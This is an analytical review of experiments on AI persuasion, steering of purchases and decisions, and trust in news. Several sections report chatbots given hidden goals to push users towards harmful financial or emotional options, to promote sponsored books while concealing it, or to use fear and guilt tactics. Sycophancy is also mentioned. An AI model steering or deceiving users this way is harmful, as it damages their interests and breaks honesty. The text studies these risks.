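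The results on information are more convincing. In September, instructions to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mix of other instructions. The two had almost the same effect on signing, about 12 and 13 points. In March, issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for signing.

In September, the versions that participants rated as teaching them most also tended to change attitudes most, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between self-reported learning and signing was −0.15. The March figures were similar, at 0.85 and −0.16. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because even a reliability of 0.5 would only reduce a correlation of 0.87 to about 0.6. Some of the correlation with attitudes may arise because people who have changed their minds are more inclined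 to say that they learned something.

The issue-information strategy still led people to sign, with about four fifths of the average effect of all eight strategies. It had no advantage over the alternatives for signatures, although it had a clear one for attitudes. A laboratory that tested its models only with the most informative instructions, and only on attitudes, would miss strategies that are better at producing signatures.

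A person's attitudes and actions may still be related. In a study by Caffier and colleagues, participants gave more to charity appeals they rated as more persuasive, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.38. Such a correlation across people and messages can be positive even when the strategies that change attitudes most don't produce the most action.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

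Hackenburg and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from research on election campaigns. Persuasion, in this narrower sense, means changing the minds of people who disagree, while mobilisation means getting people who already agree to act. The distinction would explain why the chatbots changed attitudes mostly among non-supporters but behaviour mostly among supporters.

An opponent of a petition to protect trees might move from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale after hearing new facts about woodland, but still not care enough to give an email address. A supporter who was already at 6 has little to learn, but a nudge to sign now, before she forgets, could be enough to get her signature. A strategy built on facts would therefore work better with the opponent, and one built on planning would work better with the supporter.

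A ceiling on the attitude scale could produce part of this pattern artificially, because a supporter who starts at 7 cannot score higher but can still sign. The researchers checked and report that ceilings do not account for the difference. A ceiling also would not explain why the signing effects were concentrated among supporters.

A single process that produces both results is harder to rule out. Suppose people sign once their motivation passes 70 on some internal scale, and a conversation adds 10 to everyone's. A supporter at 65 will now sign, while an opponent at 30 will not, even though the conversation moved both equally. So although signing and attitude change occurred in different people, this does not establish that persuasion and mobilisation work differently. The information result is stronger evidence that they do, because changing the strategy changed attitudes a good deal and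 signing hardly at all.

Either way, a campaign with many passive sympathisers may gain more from getting them to act than from winning over opponents.

### Persuasive petitions that nobody signs

Evidence from a real petition site also suggests that more persuasive text does not always bring more signatures. In 2023 Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description, launching it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada ten weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay as a natural experiment, comparing the change in petitions in the first three countries with the change in Australia over the same period.

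They estimate that people with access to the tool used it for over half of the petitions they wrote. Petitions grew by about 55 words, from a median of 110, and their vocabulary became more varied and more difficult. Raters judged a sample of petitions written with access much more persuasive than petitions written without it. Yet the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (interval 1.55 to 7.74), on a site where only 28 percent of petitions reach that number. The share that drew a comment within a month did not change detectably.

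The tool may have made petitions too similar, since their average similarity rose by 9 percent. Good writing may also have lost its value as a signal of effort. Before the tool, well-written petitions did better, perhaps partly because people who put effort into the text also put effort into sharing it. Afterwards, ratings of quality and persuasiveness predicted success weakly or negatively. A third possibility is that readers' attention is limited, so improving every petition at once helps none of them.

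This result doesn't contradict the 19.7-point effect. The tool wrote a static text for whoever saw it, while the chatbots talked with paid participants for several minutes and could respond to what each person wrote. The estimate also depends on Australian petitions showing what would have happened elsewhere, although the researchers found similar results when they added New Zealand and India. Asking people how persuasive a text seems is a poor substitute for counting signatures when evaluating persuasion.

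### Asking for money

The final experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the strongest comparison between AI and human fundraisers. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, and paid them £140 an hour. Participants typed messages to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which, or talked with an AI about a non-political topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

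Compared with the neutral conversation, canvassers raised donations by 6.6p per person and the AI by 21.3p. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is less certain than the 14.7p difference because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with canvassers, and the AI's donors gave more, by an amount equal to 12.9 percent of the bonus. The second figure is harder to interpret because it compares only donors, and people who donated after talking with an AI may differ from those who donated after talking with a canvasser.

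The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. They did not test other instructions, so the experiment can't show that these facts were the reason the AI outperformed the canvassers. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms they were asked about, including emotional ones its instructions did not target. People who felt convinced may simply have given high marks for everything.

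Linch objects that the donations were fractions of a pound and may not generalise to real giving, and the researchers also call the decision low-stakes. By comparison, the canvassing firm has raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, who gave an average of about £36.50 each of their own money. A person might give away 50p of an unexpected bonus with little thought but hesitate over £36.50, and a canvasser's experience may matter more when someone hesitates. The canvassers in the study could also communicate only by typing, with copying and pasting disabled.

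About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. This result matters much more for regular giving, which donors can cancel later, than for a single gift, which the charity already has.

Caffier and colleagues tested short written appeals instead of conversations. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six posts of up to 280 characters from six cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities as they liked.

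The human writers in the first experiment were students trained in behavioural science. The average AI post received 14.2 percent of the bonus and the average human post 12.7 percent. In the second experiment, the writers were ordinary Americans who wrote some of their appeals for people like themselves and could win $10 for the most effective ones. The average AI post received 13.3 percent and the average human post 10.5 percent. The average AI post therefore received 0.15 of a cent more than the average human post in the first experiment and 0.28 of a cent more in the second.

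The researchers also tailored some posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and deliberately mismatched others. Accurately tailored posts raised more than generic ones only in the second experiment, where readers donated 13.7 percent of the bonus compared with 11.1 percent. Mismatched posts raised less than accurately tailored ones in both experiments.

These experiments cannot show whether the posts increased giving, because every group saw appeals. All six charities competed for the same 10 cents on the same page, so a better post could win money by taking it from another charity. The result is therefore closer to the charity-switching task than to the Save the Children experiment, where the neutral conversation shows what people would have given anyway. A charity might still care about winning a larger share. To find out whether AI appeals increase overall giving, a researcher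 would have to show some people only AI posts and others only human posts, then compare how much of the bonus each group kept.

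## Decisions and their quality

To influence a decision is to change which option a person chooses, when they choose it, or whether they choose at all. This often happens through a change in opinion, but it doesn't have to. Suppose an employee has until Friday to pick one of three pension funds and asks a chatbot for help. She might think funds A and B are equally good and take whichever one the chatbot lists first. The chatbot might leave out fund C, which she would have chosen if she had remembered it. Or it might keep suggesting one more comparison until the deadline passes and her employer puts her money in a default fund. In each case, a survey could record the same opinion of every fund before and after the conversation, even though the chatbot changed where her money went.

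### Measuring how far a decision moves

When people choose among options, researchers can compare the share who pick each one with and without the AI's influence. For numerical judgements, such as estimates of a price or a risk, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose someone expects a repair to cost £100, a chatbot tells them £200, and they settle on £140. The weight of advice is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.4, so they moved 40 percent of the way to the chatbot's figure. A value of 0 means they ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative number means they moved away from it. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to what the person already thought. Someone who moves from £198 to £208 after hearing £200 has a weight of advice of 5. As with attitude ratings,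 an average doesn't show who moved.

The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the final answer is better than the first. The move from £100 to £140 cuts the error from £50 to £10 if the repair really costs £150, but raises it from £10 to £50 if the repair costs £90.

### Order and omission in a bookshop

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how easily a chatbot can steer a purchase. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software secretly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, at random, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and their effects did not differ significantly between models.

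| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

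Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and detection accuracy is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Order alone had little effect. The search engine's result was indistinguishable from chance, and the neutral chatbot's was above chance but not clearly above the search engine's. Readers usually prefer some books to others, and order may matter more to someone with no preference, like the employee with two equally good funds.

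Playing down the unsponsored books, which is close to omission, seems to have mattered much more. Chatbots told to promote wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach warnings or caveats to the unsponsored books, and 42 points more likely to describe them in a flat, perfunctory way. The caveats and the flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. Outright fabrication was rare, so a fact-checker would have found little wrong with most of these conversations. However, the researchers did not vary the tactics at random, and a model may talk down the alternatives more when a shopper already seems interested in the sponsored book.

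Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are far from sufficient to protect shoppers, but their data are less decisive. The labelled chatbot's rate was 5.7 points lower, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −12.5 to 1. The labels may therefore have done nothing, or they may have removed a fair part of the effect. The two groups also came from separate studies, one in January 2026 and one in February. There is much stronger evidence that labels leave most of the effect in place, since the labelled chatbot's rate of 55.5 percent is still far above chance.

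### Bayesian persuasion

Bayesian persuasion, a theory Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, gives economists a formal way to measure influence through selective disclosure. Cheng and You (2025) apply it to AI in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. In the theory, a sender first commits publicly to a rule for what it will disclose in each situation. The receiver sees the resulting message, updates her beliefs correctly, and takes the action that is best for her given those beliefs.

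Suppose that 20 percent of a shop's books suit a certain reader, who buys a book only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of suiting her. With no information she buys nothing. If the seller tells her truthfully which books suit her, she buys 20 percent of them. But the seller can do better by recommending every suitable book and a quarter of the unsuitable ones:

share of books recommended = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

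chance that a recommended book suits her = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

She now buys every recommended book, which is 40 percent of the stock. The persuasion gain is the sender's expected payoff under its best disclosure rule minus its payoff with no disclosure. If the seller's payoff is the share of books sold, the gain is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4.

The reader's average belief is still 0.2, because she gives 40 percent of the books a 50 percent chance of suiting her and the other 60 percent no chance (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2). The average stays the same under every disclosure rule in the theory, because a rational person cannot expect honest evidence to push her beliefs in a particular direction. A survey that reported only average beliefs would therefore show no effect, even though sales rose from zero to 40 percent of the books. Half of the books she buys are unsuitable, so if a bad book harms her as much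 as a good one benefits her, she is no better off than if she had bought nothing.

The theory can also describe delay. Cheng and You discuss a model by the economist Ely in which the situation may turn bad at any moment. For example, an investor may plan to leave a fund once she thinks it is more likely than not to be in trouble. An adviser who wants her to stay says nothing until her doubts reach that level. From then on, the adviser reveals bad news at random times, so each day without a warning gives her a reason to wait longer.

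Real shoppers rarely know the rule that produces a recommendation. A shopper who doesn't know that a chatbot is promoting certain books will treat its advice as better evidence than it is, so the seller can steer her further than the theory allows.

Cheng and You used persuasion gains to compare models and found larger gains for stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, but the receiver in their tests was another language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Forty-five people reviewed 149 transcripts and generally found the receiver's changes of belief reasonable, which supports the simulation but does not measure influence on humans. The tests also defined the sender's payoff as how far the receiver's stance moved towards a claim, so in practice they measured attitude change in a simulated person.

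### Decisions with a known right answer

A decision can change without getting worse, so researchers need a standard for judging its quality. The simplest approach is to ask questions that have a right answer.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 888 people took an online quiz of ten two-choice questions, with rewards for accuracy. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had to argue for. Software decided at random, for each question, whether that answer was correct.

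| Quiz takers' partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2 percent of the time. Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for a falsehood. The average of those two accuracy rates is 68.8 percent, almost the same as for people working alone. Researchers who ignored the direction of the advice would have concluded that Claude hardly affected people's decisions.

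In a follow-up with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3 reduced accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers, so the effect is not limited to Claude.

The influence weakened as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over human persuaders, measured by how often people chose the answer it argued for, started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a question on which quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their compliance fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. Compliance barely changed among people with human partners, so it seems more likely that people learned to discount Claude's advice than that those who resisted once were harder to persuade in general. About half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers,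 and a model that misled people only occasionally would give them fewer chances to learn to discount it.

More influence does not always make decisions better or worse. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Some also saw a written explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not detectably change the accuracy of people's judgments.

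Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. If explanations make people follow all predictions 5 points more often, they gain on the 70 percent that are right and lose on the 30 percent that are wrong:

change in accuracy = 5 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = 2 points

With only 40 people in each of eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a change that small. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Some people may have been slower because they were still reading, not because they were hesitating, since the timer started as soon as the text had finished appearing.

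Researchers can clearly judge whether a decision was right when the question has a known answer, but most of the decisions that advertisers and campaigns care about, such as what to buy or whom to support, don't have one. Liu and colleagues also barred quiz takers from searching the web, which is how many people would check a piece of trivia.

### The person's own interest

An option can be bad for a particular person even when no option is right for everyone. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants requests from an imaginary user who wanted, for example, a fitness tracker within a budget or advice on a conflict with a close friend. Each request came with four options, one designed to suit the user and three designed to cause harm. The harmful products were one that might not exist, one over budget, and one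 with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. The harmful responses to emotional problems were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the options, talked with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. A manipulative version had the hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and a third version had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

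| Version of the chatbot | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8 percent for the neutral version and 62.3 percent for the one with only a hidden goal. The gap is large either way.)

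The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how many people switched. This doesn't show that tactics are useless, because each group had only about 39 people and the version without the list was still instructed to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities. Few participants were suspicious, and about 87 percent of those who talked with the version that had only a hidden goal described it as helpful.

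The weakness of this standard is that somebody has to decide what is in the person's interest. Sabour and colleagues made that decision for an imaginary user, and the participants had nothing at stake. In real life, someone short of cash this month might sensibly prefer a low initial price, even with a subscription attached.

Another approach is to let people judge their own choices once they know what happened. After the shopping task, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or trade it for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences among the five groups. The researchers interpret this as genuine conviction, because people who had only gone along with the chatbot should have been more willing to take the money.

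But the offer can detect only some losses. Suppose a reader values one book at $6 and another at $2, and a chatbot steers her to the second. She would keep either book rather than take $1, so the test records no harm even though she has lost $4 of value. Offering several sums would give a better estimate of what each book was worth to her.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books, and by 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had kept their book initially, so a fall of 5 points is roughly one in seven of those people. Some who changed their decision may have realised that the book was a poor fit, while others may have liked it just as much but resented the manipulation.

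### Where informed deliberation leads

Political decisions are harder to judge by either standard, because people disagree about the right answer and many voters want to do more than serve their own interests. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI's influence with what happens when people deliberate under good conditions. Its model is the Deliberative Poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

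Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, either about one of these topics or, in the control group, about travel. Unlike in most persuasion experiments, the models were not instructed to change anyone's mind.

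Proposals that gained support in the Deliberative Polls tended to gain support in the AI conversations too. The control group showed no such pattern, so chatting with a model does not by itself explain it. The association is evidence that ordinary conversations with these models move opinion in broadly the same direction as careful deliberation. This evidence does not extend to models instructed to persuade.

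In the Deliberative Polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but in the AI conversations it did not detectably change (+0.03). The researchers suggest one possible reason, which they did not test, is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A group of fellow citizens is less likely to do that.

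The argument for this standard, which Hewitt and colleagues call procedural, is that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on a fair way to think about them. But their test compares only the results of the two processes. A chatbot that frightened people into supporting a proposal would pass if deliberation had also raised support for it, and one that gave people important new facts could fail. They acknowledge that similar shifts can come from different mechanisms, and warn against training models to match the polls. The standard also depends on old polls staying relevant, and the researchers left out immigration because too much had changed.

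A decision can be good by one standard and bad by another. For example, if deliberation leads people to support a tax they would have to pay, they have decided well by the standard of informed deliberation but badly by the standard of their financial interest. Researchers therefore need to choose their standard before they see the results, or they could pick whichever one makes a model look harmful or harmless.

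### Ten thousand people and no right answer

The largest experiments on AI manipulation use none of these standards. The policy study by Akbulut and colleagues, which used a fictitious petition and donation, was one part of a Google DeepMind project with 10,101 participants in the same three countries. In the finance part, people divided a hypothetical sum, such as £1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small real bonus in the split they had chosen. In the health part, they chose between two invented supplements, one generally stronger and the other gentler. They could then ask to see a health adviser, or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

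In every part, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal of steering people to one side. With "explicit steering", it was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. With "non-explicit steering", it was given no tactics and was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive. The control groups again read one-sided cards.

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In finance, 502 people started out preferring the other fund. After a conversation with explicit steering, 327 of them switched and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327/175 = 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54.

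odds ratio = 1.87 / 0.54 ≈ 3.4

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the cards. Here, the ratio was 3.4, but people were less than twice as likely to switch (65 versus 35 percent), not 3.4 times as likely.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved further towards the side they already favoured | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Switched sides | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
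| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The first number in each pair is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. A dagger means the 95 percent confidence interval excludes 1.

The model had a clear effect on money decisions only in finance, where 60 to 62 percent of people who talked with it invested some of their bonus, compared with 52 percent of those who read the cards. Nobody can say whether those were bad investments, because the funds were fictitious and the model argued for the stable fund in some conversations and the risky one in others. Akbulut and colleagues treat changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harmful outcomes, but they measured influence rather than harm.

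Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of Gemini's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Despite this difference, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions, while one outcome did in finance and two did in health. The policy result does not rule out a moderate effect, because the share of people who switched sides was about 3 points higher under explicit steering, with an interval of roughly −3 to 9.

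The counts of tactics are uncertain. The model that counted them was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time on a set of difficult cases.

Individual tactics were not consistently related to success either. People were less likely to change their beliefs when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change them when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. No tactic was significantly related to what people did. Appeals to fear and guilt may backfire, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

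### What the static cards cannot separate

Gemini and the cards differed in much more than manipulation. People talked with Gemini for at least five turns, and it answered whatever they asked and could supply more information than six short cards. An honest chatbot arguing for the same fund might also have outperformed the cards. The odds ratios therefore combine the effects of conversation and manipulation without separating them.

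Comparing the two kinds of steering comes closer to isolating the effect of manipulation, because both groups talked with the same model about the same choice. The groups usually differed little. But the non-explicit version sometimes used manipulative tactics too, so the comparison is between more and less manipulation. Sabour and colleagues' neutral chatbot is a better control for the effect of a hidden goal, because everyone talked with a chatbot and only some of the chatbots worked against the user.

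The cards also make the three subjects hard to compare. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Among people who could move further towards the side they already favoured, 58 percent did so after reading the health cards and only 17 percent after reading the finance cards. With explicit steering, the figures were 59 percent in health and 49 percent in finance. On this outcome, the model's large advantage in finance is due in large part to the weakness of the finance cards. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the cards could explain part of the pattern. Another possible reason is that safety training made the model's answers on medical subjects stiff, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable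 there.

Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to sign, seek advice or commit money in the policy and health parts. These results combine people who talked with the model and people who read cards, so the difference may reflect a greater general willingness to take part rather than greater susceptibility to AI.

A cleaner experiment would randomly assign each person to one of three conversations with the same model, matched for length. In the first, the model would set out both sides. In the second, it would argue for one option using only accurate and relevant reasons. In the third, it would argue for the same option with manipulative tactics added. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of honest advocacy, and comparing the last two would measure what manipulation adds.

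## Trust in the source and in everyone else

Some of Gemini's replies in the Google DeepMind experiments cast doubt on sources such as the news media. A chatbot might do this only to win an argument, but creating doubt can also be the main aim. Someone who stops believing a newspaper may then ignore its reports on subjects that never came up in the conversation.

Trust is willingness to depend on someone or something. An AI can influence people through their trust in it, because they may accept a trusted adviser's claims without checking them. It can also change their trust in third parties, such as news media, officials, elections or other people. Trust differs from reliance, which is behaviour, such as reading a newspaper or acting on its reports, and from trustworthiness, which is a property of the newspaper, such as how often those reports are right. A commuter may rely every day on a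 bus company she doesn't trust, because no other bus goes to her office, and an investor may trust a broker who is stealing from him.

### How researchers measure trust

Most studies ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I trust the media". Longer questionnaires can separate kinds of trust. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) uses an 11-item scale that distinguishes trust in an AI's competence (functionality trust) from trust in its good intentions and integrity (human-like trust). Survey respondents have nothing at stake, so their answers can express political loyalty as easily as a judgement about reliability. Respondents must also decide for themselves what "the media" means.

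Trust games put money at stake. A participant might receive £10 and choose how much to send to a stranger. The researchers triple that amount, and the stranger decides how much to send back. A participant who expects a fair return should send a lot. But *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) points out that some people send money even when the rules forbid the other player to return any, so part of what looks like trust is generosity. Researchers can separate the two by running both versions. If people send £6 in the ordinary game and £2 when nothing can come back, about £4 reflects an expectation of repayment. The game is hard to adapt to measure trust in a newspaper or an election.

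The weight of advice measures how much people follow advice, which is closer to reliance than to trust. People may follow a chatbot because they are in a hurry, or ignore a doctor they trust because they already know the answer.

Willingness to share information has a similar weakness, since people also share things to mock them. In an experiment in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), participants found news with an AI label less credible whatever its subject, but were less willing to share it only when it was political.

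### Distrusted speakers can still persuade

Readers generally say they trust AI-written material less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, people rate headlines with an AI label as less accurate even when they are true, and they trust AI-run news outlets less than trained journalists. In one of the experiments it reviews, readers judged AI-labelled articles accurate and fair but less trustworthy.

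Two experiments found no sign that a less trusted speaker persuades less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, in which messages moved views of public policies by almost 10 points. Labels attributing the messages to AI or to a human expert did not change this effect, although most participants believed the labels.

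Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst varied a chatbot's supposed nationality. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated either government surveillance or social media with a chatbot that argued against their view. For half, the chatbot was labelled "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and for the other half "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Before the conversation, human-like trust was 0.26 standard deviations lower for the Chinese label, while functionality trust was the same. Afterwards, attitudes had moved towards the chatbot's position by about 10 points out of 100, with no detectable difference between the labels.

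The experiment had no neutral conversation as a control, so some of the 10-point shift may be drift. That doesn't affect the comparison between labels, but the researchers could rule out only a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations, or roughly 5 points, half the total shift. They conclude that labelling an AI's origin may offer weak protection against foreign influence. However, the label they tested was mild and appeared in an introduction that praised the model as a technological achievement. A warning that a rival government controlled the chatbot might have had more effect.

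Trust in AI can also shape trust in other sources. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people political news with credibility scores from an AI. The scores influenced judgements of the news more than likes and shares did. Whoever controls such a score could use people's trust in the AI to lower their trust in an accurate newspaper.

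### More suspicion without more skill

Many studies of misinformation test whether people believe false claims. A campaign that spreads distrust can look like a success on such a test. Suppose researchers show people a mixture of true and false news items before and after a campaign:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted | 80% | 60% |
| False items accepted | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
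| Response criterion (c) | −0.29 | +0.29 |

Belief in falsehoods has halved, but people are no better at telling true from false. They have simply become more suspicious of everything.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish signals from noise. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, applies it to news. The theory assumes that each item seems true to some degree, that true items seem truer on average, and that a person accepts any item above a threshold. Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages for true and false items. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. A positive c means that the person leans towards rejecting items, and a negative c towards accepting them.

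d′ = z(true items accepted) − z(false items accepted)

c = −½ × [z(true items accepted) + z(false items accepted)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 40 percent becomes −0.25. Before the campaign, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. Afterwards it is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09, so only the threshold has moved.

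*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this pattern in an experiment with 897 Canadians in November 2023. Some participants watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Others watched a video about AI art or no video. Everyone then judged four real news items and four AI-generated false ones. Compared with no video, the disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16 percent, which is an increase in probability of roughly 4 percentage points. The effect was similar for true and false items, and participants' ability to tell them apart (d′) barely differed, at 0.14 with the video and 0.12 without.

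The evidence for increased suspicion is weaker than it appears. The 16 percent figure comes from an analysis that treats each person's eight answers as if they came from eight people, which probably overstates its precision. When Tulin and colleagues calculated a criterion for each person, the three groups did not differ significantly. The items were also so difficult that people scored only slightly above chance, and the video gave no advice on spotting fakes.

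Training people to recognise manipulative techniques need not make them more suspicious in general. Researchers had worried that "inoculation" games and videos, which provide this training, might only raise suspicion. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discrimination with no general rise in suspicion.

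Many people may already be too suspicious of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

People can reject a fake without being skilled at detecting fakes. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's General al-Burhan appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), commenters mostly distrusted the post, but only 10.3 percent of comments mentioned the use of AI. Commenters mainly judged the recording by its source and by whether it fitted their politics. They might also have disbelieved a genuine recording with the same content.

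People can also be suspicious of one side only, which an average over all claims could hide. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* therefore measures discrimination and bias separately for pro-Russian and anti-Russian claims, using a 2022 survey of 19,037 people in 19 countries. People who got their news through messaging apps had lower discrimination and stronger biases, though a survey can't establish that the apps caused this.

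### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the probability that people assign to a genuine recording being fake. If voters think that 40 of every 100 damaging recordings are fabricated, and have no other information about a particular recording, the dividend is 0.4.

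Digital signatures that prove where a recording came from would remove the dividend for signed recordings but raise it for unsigned ones. Suppose 60 of the 100 recordings are genuine, 48 of those are signed, and forgers can't sign. The unsigned recordings are then 12 genuine ones and 40 fakes, so the dividend on an unsigned recording rises to 40/52, or 0.77. A witness who films a crime on an old phone that can't sign recordings would therefore be easier to dismiss than before.

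*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which a politician had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In the denials, the politician either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

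Among participants who read about the scandal, the first denial raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to 32–34 percent. When participants saw the scandal on video, denials had no clear effect in three of four comparisons.

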